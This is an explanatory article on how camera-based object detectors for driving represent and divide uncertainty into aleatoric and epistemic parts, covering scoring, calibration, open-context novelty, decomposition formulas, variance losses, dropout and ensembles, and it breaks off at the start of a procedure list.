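# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in camera-based object detectors operating in open contexts

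## What does a camera-based object detector report, and what can it be uncertain about?

An object detector is a computer model that takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, driver-assistance systems and mobile robots use detectors to find objects in camera images so that other software can track and avoid them. Nearly all of today's detectors are deep neural networks. Developers train them by fitting millions of internal weights to photographs on which people have drawn and labelled the correct boxes.

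A detector can make mistakes because the image lacks necessary information, as when fog hides a pedestrian's outline. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty. A detector can also make mistakes on a clear image if its training photographs contained nothing like the object shown, which is epistemic uncertainty. The distinction matters in practice because more training photographs can reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot restore an outline that the camera never recorded.

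### From one image to a short list

*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) splits the typical detector into a base network, a detection head and a post-processing stage. The base network converts the pixels of an image from a car's camera into feature maps, which are grids of numbers summarising each patch of the image. The detection head uses these maps to compute candidate boxes and class scores, and post-processing removes some of the candidates.

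The head produces far more boxes than there are objects, since the number of objects in an image is not known in advance. In many designs, the network starts from a dense grid of template boxes, or anchors, and adjusts and scores every one (Harakeh, Smart and Waslander, *BayesOD*, 2019). In the current real-time detector described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the dense head emits 8,400 candidates per image, each with four numbers for the box and one score per class. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, that comes to about 700,000 numbers per image.

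Most candidate boxes cover road, sky or wall, and a threshold on the confidence score discards them. Several usually survive for each real object, so most detectors then remove duplicates through non-maximum suppression, which *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes as a recurring part of the pipeline. This step measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) sets out the classical algorithm, which moves the highest-scoring box to the final list, sets the score to zero for every remaining box that overlaps it too much, and repeats. A softer version lowers those scores instead of setting them to zero.

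Non-maximum suppression is crude because overlap alone does not show whether two boxes are duplicates or cover two people walking arm in arm. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, which Feng and colleagues used in their experiments, it keeps only one of two pedestrians' boxes if their IoU is 0.6. Harakeh and colleagues also object that discarding boxes loses information about how much the network's predictions for a single object disagreed.

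Some newer detectors don't need the suppression step. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes designs in which a fixed set of predictions exchange information inside the network, so that fewer duplicates arise. YOLO26 uses a duplicate-free head by default, with at most 300 detections per image, and keeps the dense head with suppression as an option that is usually slightly more accurate. With either approach, the rest of the car receives a short list of boxes, classes and scores.

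### Right, wrong and missed

An evaluator grades such a list by comparing it with hand-drawn boxes. A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and its IoU with the hand-drawn box reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it is a false positive. A hand-drawn box that no detection matches is a missed object, or false negative.

Suppose the hand-drawn box around a nearby pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. The rest of this invented street scene might look as follows.

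| In the street | In the detector's list | Outcome at an IoU threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car | "car", score 0.97, IoU 0.85 | True positive |
| Nearby pedestrian | "person", score 0.91, IoU 0.60 | True positive |
| Distant pedestrian in fog | nothing | Missed object |
| Poster of a man on a bus shelter | "person", score 0.74 | False positive |
| Motorised tricycle, a class absent from training | "car", score 0.93 | False positive |

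Precision, the share of detections that are right, is two out of four here. Recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector found, is two out of three. Both depend on the overlap threshold. Two of the driving datasets that Feng and colleagues used set it at 0.7. At that threshold, the same detection of the nearby pedestrian counts as a false positive, and the pedestrian counts as missed.

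If the annotators had no "tricycle" category, they drew no box around the tricycle, so a detector that missed it entirely would not be penalised in evaluation.

### Existence, class and location

A detector can be unsure whether an object is present, what class it belongs to, and where its edges are. A poster of a person can make presence uncertain, since no person is standing there. The class of a small van seen from behind can be uncertain because it may be a car or a truck. When a hedge hides the back half of a car, the car's presence and class may be clear, but its rear edge could be anywhere along a metre or so of the hedge.

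Feng and colleagues divide a detector's uncertainty into class ("semantic") and location ("spatial") uncertainty. Engineers who design a car's motion planning have reason to separate out uncertainty about whether an object exists, because braking hard for an object that isn't there is also dangerous. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) does this, and uses the term "phantom" for a reported object that may not exist.

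The confidence score combines these uncertainties, and different detectors compute it differently. In the original YOLO design, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents it, the score is the product of the probability that the box contains an object, the probability of the class given an object, and the expected IoU. If these factors are 0.95, 0.65 and 0.97, the score is 0.60 and the main uncertainty is about what the object is. Swapping the first two factors gives the same score, but the main uncertainty is then about whether the object exists.

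Detectors usually report least about the uncertainty of an object's location. *Gaussian YOLOv3* (2019) starts from the observation that its parent model, YOLOv3, scored the presence of an object and its classes but not the box coordinates. Several later YOLO versions predicted each side of the box as a probability distribution over (typically) 16 positions but kept only the average, and YOLO26 has dropped the distribution to make the head lighter. A missed object has no row in the detector's output list, so it cannot be given a score of any kind.

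### Two sources of doubt: fog and the tricycle

A detector can be uncertain about an object's existence, class and location. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe the source of this uncertainty, and either source can affect any of the three.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains, given the model's inputs, however much training data is added. In thick fog, a pedestrian and a signpost 60 metres away may produce almost the same grey smear. From a million more foggy photographs, the network would learn how often such smears are people, but not whether this one is. The definition specifies the inputs because additional ones, such as a thermal image or a second photograph taken ten metres closer, could distinguish the pedestrian from the signpost.

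Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or an unsuitable model, and more knowledge could reduce it. Feng and colleagues mention the motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities and very rare in Western Europe. A detector trained only on European streets may have no sound basis for classifying one, even in a sharp image taken in full sunlight. Training it on enough labelled pictures of tricycles would remove most of the difficulty.

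Real cases usually involve both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If the training photographs all came from clear days, a pedestrian in fog is hard to detect partly because of the fog and partly because the network was not trained on foggy images. Adding such images to the training set would remove only the second difficulty.

Writers also apply "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to different things. Feng and colleagues divide a prediction's total uncertainty into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. *Searching for the unknown*, an article from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute for cognitive systems, applies the terms to parts of the vehicle. It classes inaccurate sensor measurements as aleatoric and the AI's limited preparation for unfamiliar situations as epistemic. Under the article's usage, uncertainty about the pedestrian in fog is aleatoric because it comes from the camera,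 but dividing the prediction's uncertainty could show a large epistemic part in the same case.

### Why a high score settles neither

A score of 0.93 can be read as a 93% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 93% of all detections with scores near 0.93 are correct. Hammam (2026), in *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, writes that the confidence scores of neural networks do not reliably reflect the uncertainty of their predictions. Even good calibration is an average over conditions like those of the test images, so it is not guaranteed to hold in fog if the test images include none.

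The arithmetic of the score explains part of the trouble with unfamiliar objects. The network first computes a raw number, or logit, for each class. A common final step, the softmax, turns the logits *l* into scores that add up to 1:

score of class *c* = exp(*l*<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*l*<sub>k</sub>)

Suppose the tricycle produces logits of 4 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 1 for "bicycle". The softmax score for "car" is then 54.6 / 60.0, or 0.91. If all three logits were 10 lower, indicating weak evidence for every class, the score would still be 0.91, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Many detectors add a "background" class for everything else, but they learn it from the training images, which did not include tricycles.

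*Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) includes a photograph of sheep that Faster R-CNN, trained without a sheep class, labelled as cows and horses with confidences of 90%, 93% and 98%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, a confidence threshold high enough to reject 95% of such errors also rejected more than half of the correct detections.

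The score is a better guide to aleatoric uncertainty than to epistemic uncertainty. Feng and colleagues hold that the usual softmax training captures aleatoric uncertainty about class, so a high score in familiar conditions is some evidence that the image was not ambiguous. The score still doesn't measure uncertainty about the position of the box's edges. A low score doesn't identify the cause of the uncertainty either, since a pedestrian in fog and an unfamiliar type of vehicle can both score 0.4.

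### Open contexts

All this matters more on public roads because developers cannot list in advance everything a detector will meet there, as they nearly can on a fenced factory floor. Public roads are an open context. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) uses this term for surroundings with infinitely many characteristics and interactions, which no specification can express completely. The surroundings also keep changing, and a new type of vehicle may appear a year after the detector's release. Which details matter depends partly on the sensor. For example, metal structures can disturb a radar, while low sun is a problem for a camera.

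A detector in an open context faces two kinds of novelty, domain shift and unknown objects. Domain shift is a change in image conditions between training and use, such as from clear weather to fog, that makes familiar objects like cars and people look different. An unknown object belongs to a class that the detector was not trained to recognise, and it may appear even in a clear, well-lit image.

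A detector can perform much worse on a new dataset even when the object classes stay the same. Feng and colleagues trained a standard detector on one driving dataset, BDD100K, and tested it on cars and pedestrians in that dataset and two others. Its mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall on which 100% is perfect, was 40.6% on BDD100K, 37.1% on KITTI and 5.3% on Lyft. The datasets differ in more than weather and light, so the drop on Lyft can't be attributed to image conditions alone.

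Hammam notes that a detector may either miss an unknown object or give it a familiar label with high certainty. Miller and colleagues divide unknown objects into "known unknowns", which appeared unlabelled in the training images and which the detector learned to ignore, such as lamp posts, and "unknown unknowns", which never appeared in those images. Some recent detectors, including a version of YOLO26, can recognise more kinds of object because they accept new class names as text during use. Someone still has to think of the name, unless the model's built-in vocabulary already contains it.

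### Why test drives and collected cases run out

*Dash2Sim* (2026), a project that builds driving simulations from dashcam videos of roadworks, explains that collecting rare cases by driving more becomes steadily more expensive because each extra hour yields mostly common scenes. Rare objects, road layouts, behaviours and weather also tend to occur together, which multiplies the combinations.

Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd event, and a car meets each kind on average once in 100,000 hours. The car then meets some odd event about every 100 hours, yet after 100,000 hours of test driving it will still not have met around 370 of the thousand kinds. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of such "corner cases", finds that even datasets built around rare and extreme events fail to capture their full range.

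Poddey and colleagues, who work at the car-parts maker Bosch, object more fundamentally to proving safety by mileage. They argue that statistics from a test drive apply to the road only if the drive was representative of it. In a changing environment whose contents can't be fully listed, nobody can establish that without first analysing what is relevant. Tests can also miss gaps in the training data. Developers who never thought of tricycles will leave them out of both the training data and the tests, so the detector will pass without being tested on them.

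Engineers want uncertainty estimates to help them work with this incompleteness, both while the car is driving and while it is being designed. Hammam suggests that a moving car could slow down or keep a greater distance when confidence in an object's class is low. For the design stage, Fraunhofer IKS proposes to model the vehicle's components and their connections, pass uncertainty through the model, and look for situations in which many different outcomes are possible. Neither use can replace the other, because warnings during driving come too late to change the choice of camera, and a design model contains only what its builders thought to include. Because of that second limit, Poddey and colleagues want monitors to keep checking the developers' assumptions after release.

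## How is predictive uncertainty divided into aleatoric and epistemic parts?

Engineers usually divide a prediction's uncertainty by comparing several models that fit the training data about equally well. These may be separately trained networks or randomly altered copies of one network. Each model outputs a prediction and a measure of that prediction's uncertainty. These individual uncertainties count as aleatoric, and the disagreement between the models counts as epistemic. Knowing which model was correct would remove the disagreement but leave that model's own uncertainty.

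Detectors need two versions of this calculation because they predict both the positions of box edges in pixels and a class from a list.

### Splitting the variance of a box edge

Suppose several models each predict where the left edge of a car's box lies. Each also predicts a variance, which is the average squared error it expects in that position. The total variance is then

total variance = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> σ<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> + (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> (μ<sub>t</sub> − μ̄)<sup>2</sup>

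Here *T* is the number of models, μ<sub>t</sub> is the position predicted by model *t*, σ<sub>t</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance it predicts, and μ̄ is the average of the predicted positions. Σ<sub>t</sub> means the sum over all models. The first term, the mean of the predicted variances, is the aleatoric part. The second term, the variance of the predicted means, is the epistemic part.

If five models place the edge at 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108 pixels, each with a variance of 9, the mean of the variances is 9. The average position is 104, so the squared distances from it are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, which average 8. The total is 9 + 8 = 17 square pixels, or a typical error of about 4 pixels.

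Five models that all placed the edge at 104 with a variance of 17 would have the same total, but all of it would be aleatoric. More training images might bring the first group of models into agreement and so reduce the total towards 9, but they would probably not help the second group.

### Splitting the entropy of a class

For classes, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>c</sub>

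where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability of class *c*. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and 1 bit when two classes have a probability of 0.5 each. If *p*<sub>t</sub> is the set of class probabilities from model *t* and p̄ is the average of these sets, then

*H*(p̄) = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> *H*(*p*<sub>t</sub>) + *I*

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information *I* is the epistemic part. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits this approach to Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues. Their paper *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) used the two parts to choose new training data and weigh risks in decisions.

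The table applies the formula to four models that must decide whether an object is a pedestrian.

| Probability of "pedestrian" from each model | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy: aleatoric | Mutual information: epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The average probability is 0.5 in every row, so the total is always 1 bit. A system that kept only the average could not distinguish the rows.

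Mutual information is the amount that the true class, once revealed, would be expected to tell us about which model is right. In the second row, learning that the object is a pedestrian would almost rule out the two models that gave 0.01. In the first row it would favour no model over another. The same quantity can be computed directly as the average divergence of each model's prediction from the shared average:

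*I* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> *p*<sub>t,c</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>t,c</sub> / p̄<sub>c</sub>)

In the second row, every model contributes 0.99 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.01/0.5), which is 0.92.

### From nuclear plants to camera images

The distinction is older than deep learning. Engineers debated it in the first large risk assessments of US nuclear plants, and it later became central to the study of earthquake hazards. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter in a US National Academies review, describes a method for earthquake analysis that handles the two kinds of uncertainty separately throughout. According to the chapter, much, if not most, of the work in such an analysis can be expected to go into handling uncertainty.

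In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) draw the distinction on practical grounds. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (engineers' usual word for aleatoric) if the modeller foresees no such possibility. The label therefore depends on the modeller's situation as well as on the world.

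They also warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. Suppose engineers put the chance of missing a tricycle in a single video frame at 10%. If the misses come from sensor noise that varies independently between frames, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. If the 10% is instead the chance that training left the detector unable to recognise tricycles, the chance of ten misses in a row is still 10%. An engineer who mistook the second case for the first would badly underestimate the danger.

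Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, find that engineers still often mix the two kinds of uncertainty in their calculations. In one of their examples, a structure's strength averages 50 units and its load averages 20, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. The probability of failure is then 0.27%, which reflects only random variation. But engineers estimate those averages from limited data, and if the true average strength were 45, the same formula would give about 1%. Uncertainty about the averages is epistemic and adds to the random variation, much as disagreement between detectors adds to the uncertainty each one predicts.

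Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, brought the two terms into wide use for neural networks that process images. Their work was partly motivated by a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, but their definitions do not mention the modeller. They define aleatoric uncertainty as "noise inherent in the observations" and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that enough data can remove.

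Kendall and Gal supported these definitions by applying the variance formula above to networks that estimate the distance to each point in an image. When they increased the training set from a quarter of a dataset to all of it, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78. The average aleatoric variance barely changed, from 0.506 to 0.485.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a survey that many later papers cite for the distinction, compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can use a dictionary to resolve only their uncertainty about the word.

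Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two kinds. Approximation uncertainty arises because training on limited data may not find the best model of the chosen type. Model uncertainty arises because even the best model of that type may be wrong. They say that model uncertainty is very hard to measure and that researchers usually ignore it, on the grounds that large neural networks can represent almost any relationship.

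They accept that the distinction may not matter when a system must choose immediately between two actions. It does matter when the system can delay or decline a decision, or when someone can collect more data.

### What "irreducible" depends on

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs and a given type of model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when a model receives one measurement of each object. Adding a second measurement separates the classes completely, which removes uncertainty that was aleatoric when the model had only one.

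A second sensor can similarly reduce the uncertainty about the grey smear in fog. If the smear is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a signpost, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A thermal camera that correctly identifies either object 95% of the time would cut it to about 0.29 bits. Kendall and Gal likewise write on their conference poster that greater sensor precision can explain away aleatoric uncertainty.

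Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect the extra input to raise epistemic uncertainty as it lowers aleatoric uncertainty, because a network with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. In the fog example, the developers would need to collect new paired camera and thermal images, and the detector would be poorly trained until they had enough.

The division also depends on the type of model. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, a conference abstract on earthquake hazards, explains that simpler models have larger aleatory variability and smaller epistemic uncertainty. Effects that a model leaves out appear as random scatter. Suppose a detector's box edges fall 3 pixels too far left for cars and 3 pixels too far right for trucks, and the two are equally common. An error model that ignores class treats this as random variation with a variance of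 9 square pixels. A model that includes class can remove that variation, but it requires estimating two offsets from limited data, which adds epistemic uncertainty.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the entropy-based split of predictive uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

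This dependence also explains why people who label system components can disagree with people who decompose predictions. Camera noise is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, for an engineer who must use the camera already fitted to the car. For a designer still choosing the camera, the same noise is epistemic under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's rule, because a better sensor could reduce it. Both are right, so calling noise aleatoric is incomplete without stating what is fixed.

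### Conflict is not the same as ignorance

Some critics accept the division but object to how researchers measure it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict between models better than it measures ignorance.

Consider a learner that knows nothing about an object and treats every probability of "pedestrian" from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The formula gives it 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, even though nearly all of its uncertainty might be expected to be epistemic because it has seen no data. A learner that is sure the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 gets the maximum epistemic value of 1 bit, although it has ruled out everything in between. The third and second rows of the table above show nearly the same contrast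 with four models.

Mutual information also changes when the range of plausible probabilities shifts without widening. It is 0.04 bits when the probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and about 0.07 bits when they are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before any training, both total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably be at their maximum. If both have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, even when the images are ambiguous. The average entropy avoids this result only because it is an estimate made by models that may be badly trained. In some of the paper's experiments, this estimate of the supposedly irreducible part fell as the training set grew.

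The paper doesn't dispute that mutual information measures how much the true answer would reveal about which model is right, which is useful when choosing which images to label next. The criticism matters more when a car uses mutual information to measure how little its detector knows, because the value can be low even when the models give vague, moderately different answers about a strange object.

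### Are two categories enough?

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use the two words to mean too many different things. They find "aleatoric" used for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, and the average entropy in the formula above. These can all differ. For example, a detector may remain unsure after unlimited training because its design is poor, even if the images are unambiguous.

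They also criticise Kendall and Gal's statement that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on images unlike the training data. Kendall and Gal's own results are mixed. When they took a network trained to label street scenes and tested it on indoor scenes, its aleatoric measure rose from 0.111 to 0.264, although the epistemic measure rose far more.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty in terms of the decision a prediction will inform and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the loss a model expects from the best available action. If the loss is the squared error of a position, uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to report probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, uncertainty is the entropy. This explains why box edges and classes have different formulas, and suggests that a designer with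 other priorities should use another measure. For example, an error that puts a pedestrian outside the box might deserve a larger loss than an equal error in the other direction.

On this view, the reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty from new data, which depends on how the developers collect the data and train the model. Mutual information can be a poor estimate of that fall. The paper shows this with very simple models that allow exact calculation, which rules out flawed training methods as the cause. The estimates were poor because the models had seen too little data to simulate future data accurately.

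Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual measure and the usual definition contradict each other. The proof uses two kinds of input, A and B. All the training examples are of kind A, and their labels are coin flips. A hidden fact, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label of every B example. The model must then label a B example.

The mutual information is 1 bit and the aleatoric part is zero, so all of the uncertainty counts as epistemic under this measure. But more A examples would not reduce it, so it isn't epistemic under the definition "reducible by more training data", although a single labelled B example would remove it entirely.

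The motorised tricycle is a similar case, since more photographs from streets without tricycles may not help a detector recognise them. Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data from the same source can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source can reduce. The boundary between the last two is gradual. If one image in a million shows a tricycle, the usual source will eventually supply some, but a developer would need about a million images, on average, to get the first.

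### What the defenders keep

One could reply to Young that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle by some data, not necessarily by more data from the same source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's definition allows this reading because it refers to "additional information" in general. Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if any source of data is permitted, but points out that many practical uses of the definition assume the original source. A team makes that assumption when it responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data on the same roads.

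The reply succeeds as a defence of the definition, but it means that an epistemic score alone cannot tell developers where to collect data.

The practical case for two categories also holds up against much of the criticism. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defended the division because it shows which uncertainties an engineer could reduce, and Bickford Smith and colleagues still divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts. They also report that choosing new training examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, even where mutual information was the worse estimate of long-run improvement. They attribute this to mutual information better tracking what a model will learn from the next example, which is what matters when developers add data in small steps.

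*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) keeps both categories but redefines epistemic uncertainty. It starts with all the input-output relationships that remain plausible given the training data. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average loss that would remain if one knew the true relationship. Epistemic uncertainty is the average extra loss from using the actual trained model instead.

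For a box edge, this adds a term to the variance formula. Suppose an ideal analysis of the training data would give plausible positions with a mean of 110 pixels and a variance of 8, while the five models from the first example average 104. The epistemic part is then 44, which is the variance of 8 plus 6<sup>2</sup> = 36 for the models' shared error. Adding the aleatoric part of 9 gives a total of 53 instead of 17.

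Computing the extra term requires knowing how the data were generated. Wizgall and colleagues therefore generated artificial outcomes for 13 datasets of real inputs. They found that most of the 17 methods they tested followed the spread more closely than the full epistemic quantity. Nobody has such a reference for street photographs, so a detector's epistemic estimate usually measures only disagreement among predictions. If five detectors trained on the same European images all label a tricycle "car" with a probability of 0.95, their mutual information is zero.

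## How do variance outputs, dropout and ensembles estimate the two parts in a detector?

To split the uncertainty of a box edge into aleatoric and epistemic parts, developers need predictions from several models and a variance from each. An ordinary detector provides neither, because it is a single network that outputs one number per edge. Developers add outputs for the variance, which they treat as the aleatoric estimate. For the epistemic estimate, they run altered copies of one network or several separately trained networks.

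The extra outputs add almost no computation, but repeated runs add a lot. Repeated runs also require working out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object, a step that classifiers of whole images don't need.

### Training a network to predict its own error

Annotators draw boxes, but they don't write down how uncertain each edge is. The network has to learn the variance from its own errors, through the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. For one coordinate the usual choice is the Gaussian loss:

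loss = (*y* − μ)<sup>2</sup> / (2σ<sup>2</sup>) + ½ log σ<sup>2</sup>

Here *y* is the hand-drawn position, μ is the predicted position, σ<sup>2</sup> is the predicted variance and log is the natural logarithm. Apart from a constant, the expression is the negative logarithm of the height at *y* of a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ.

If the network misplaces an edge by 10 pixels, the loss is 50 with σ = 1 but only 2.8 with σ = 10, so training raises σ on such an edge. The second term keeps σ from growing too large: at σ = 100 the loss rises again to 4.6. For an edge that is only 1 pixel off, the loss is 0.5 with σ = 1 and 2.3 with σ = 10, so predicting high uncertainty everywhere would increase the loss on easy edges. For any fixed error, the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error.

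A new image has no hand-drawn box to measure the error against, so the network can only estimate it from the kinds of edge that had large errors in training. If a hedge hides the rear of a car, the network might be off by 2 pixels half the time and 14 pixels the other half, with nothing in the image to distinguish the two cases. The loss is then lowest when σ<sup>2</sup> is the average squared error, (4 + 196) / 2 = 100, so σ is 10 pixels.

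The loss also reduces the effect of training examples for which the network predicts a large σ. An example's effect on the predicted position is proportional to the error divided by σ<sup>2</sup>, so an error of 10 pixels with σ = 10 has the same effect as an error of 0.1 pixels with σ = 1. Kendall and Gal call this loss attenuation. It helps when the large error comes from a carelessly drawn box. It may do harm when the example was hard but learnable, since the network then learns less from it.

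### Gaussian YOLOv3

*Gaussian YOLOv3* put this loss into a fast detector and used the predicted variance to decide which boxes to keep. For each box, the network outputs a mean and a variance for the horizontal centre, vertical centre, width and height, which makes eight numbers instead of four. The extra outputs raised the computation per image from 99 to 99.04 billion operations and lowered the speed on a desktop graphics card from 43.6 to 43.1 images per second.

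The modified detector scales each variance to lie between 0 and 1 and averages the four into a single uncertainty *U*. The score of a box becomes

score = P(object) × P(class) × (1 − *U*)

A box with an object probability of 0.95, a class probability of 0.9 and a *U* of 0.3 gets a score of 0.60 rather than 0.86. On the KITTI driving dataset, at a score threshold of 0.5, false positives fell from 1,681 to 985 and true positives rose from 13,575 to 14,560. On the larger BDD dataset, false positives fell by 41% and true positives rose by 4%.

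Multiplying every score by a number below 1 removes boxes whether or not *U* is informative, which explains part of the fall in false positives. This rescaling cannot explain the additional true positives, which the paper attributes to loss attenuation during training. For cars in both datasets, boxes with a lower *U* also tended to have a higher IoU with the hand-drawn box, which is more direct evidence that the variance is informative.

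### Weaknesses of the Gaussian loss

*Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (Harakeh and Waslander, 2021) found that the Gaussian loss can make detectors report high uncertainty for both good and bad boxes, because it penalises a σ that is too small far more than one that is too large. The paper proposes training with the energy score instead. This score is the average distance between the true box and sample boxes drawn from the predicted distribution (1,000 in the experiments), minus half the average distance between the samples.

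The table works out both measures for a single edge that is 1 pixel off.

| Predicted σ (pixels) | Gaussian loss | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.7 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The Gaussian loss penalizes overconfidence by a factor of ten about twenty times as heavily as underconfidence by the same factor, while the energy score penalizes underconfidence more heavily.

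Harakeh and Waslander trained the anchor-free DETR and the anchor-based RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN on COCO with each loss. For DETR, switching to the energy score cut the calibration error of the predicted box distributions from 0.051 to 0.007 and raised mean average precision from 37.1% to 40.0%. RetinaNet gained less, and Faster R-CNN hardly changed. This order matches how each detector chooses its training boxes. DETR learns from many boxes that overlap the true one poorly, and these large errors inflate the variances it learns, while Faster R-CNN learns from few such boxes.

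So the harm depends on the detector, and the result doesn't contradict the gains reported in *Gaussian YOLOv3*. The baseline in that paper was trained with a squared-error loss and predicted no variance, whereas Harakeh and Waslander compared different ways of learning a variance.

The choice of training boxes causes another weakness, which changing the loss doesn't fix. RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN learn box positions mostly from candidates with an IoU between 0.5 and 0.9. Within that range, predicted uncertainty correctly falls as the boxes get better. Below an IoU of 0.5 the relation reverses, and the worst boxes have less predicted uncertainty than mediocre ones. Harakeh and Waslander suggest that the variance output was trained on too few very bad boxes. DETR, which trains on the whole range, did not show the reversal. A planner therefore couldn't rely on the variance to reject the worst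 boxes from the two anchor-based detectors.

Harakeh and Waslander treat the variance output as predictive uncertainty that reflects both kinds, whereas many writers in this field call it aleatoric. The loss supports this reading, because σ<sup>2</sup> fits the squared error whatever its cause, and a poorly trained network makes errors too. In their tests, false detections on images containing none of the 80 trained classes had higher predicted variance than false detections on ordinary COCO images. The label "aleatoric" here identifies which output produced the number, and more data could still change that number.

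### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout was originally a training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal units to zero at each training step, to make the network less dependent on any one of them. Developers normally switch it off once training ends. In 2015 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network many times, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. Each pass uses a different random selection of units, and so a slightly different network. The passes serve as the several models in the variance and entropy formulas.

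The theory behind dropout sampling treats the network's weights as uncertain. Many settings of the weights are plausible given the training data, and the ideal prediction averages over all of them. Computing that average takes too much computation for a large network, so dropout uses a random sample instead. The quality of the sample depends on the developer's choices. For example, changing the dropout rate, the share of units set to zero, can raise or lower the spread between passes even when the training data stay the same.

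A deep ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately from different random starting weights. Each network can train on the full training set, since the random starting weights and the random order of the images usually make the networks differ enough. Developers can easily remove this randomness by accident. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection*, a master's thesis from Heidelberg University, Mielke (2025) reports that the standard YOLO software by default loads the same pretrained weights every time and shuffles the images with a fixed random seed. Mielke had to change both settings to make the ensemble members differ as intended.

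### From passes to objects

*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to use Monte Carlo dropout for object detection. Its procedure, which also works for ensembles, has the following steps.

1. Run the detector on the image *T* times with dropout on, and keep the boxes and class probabilities from every pass.
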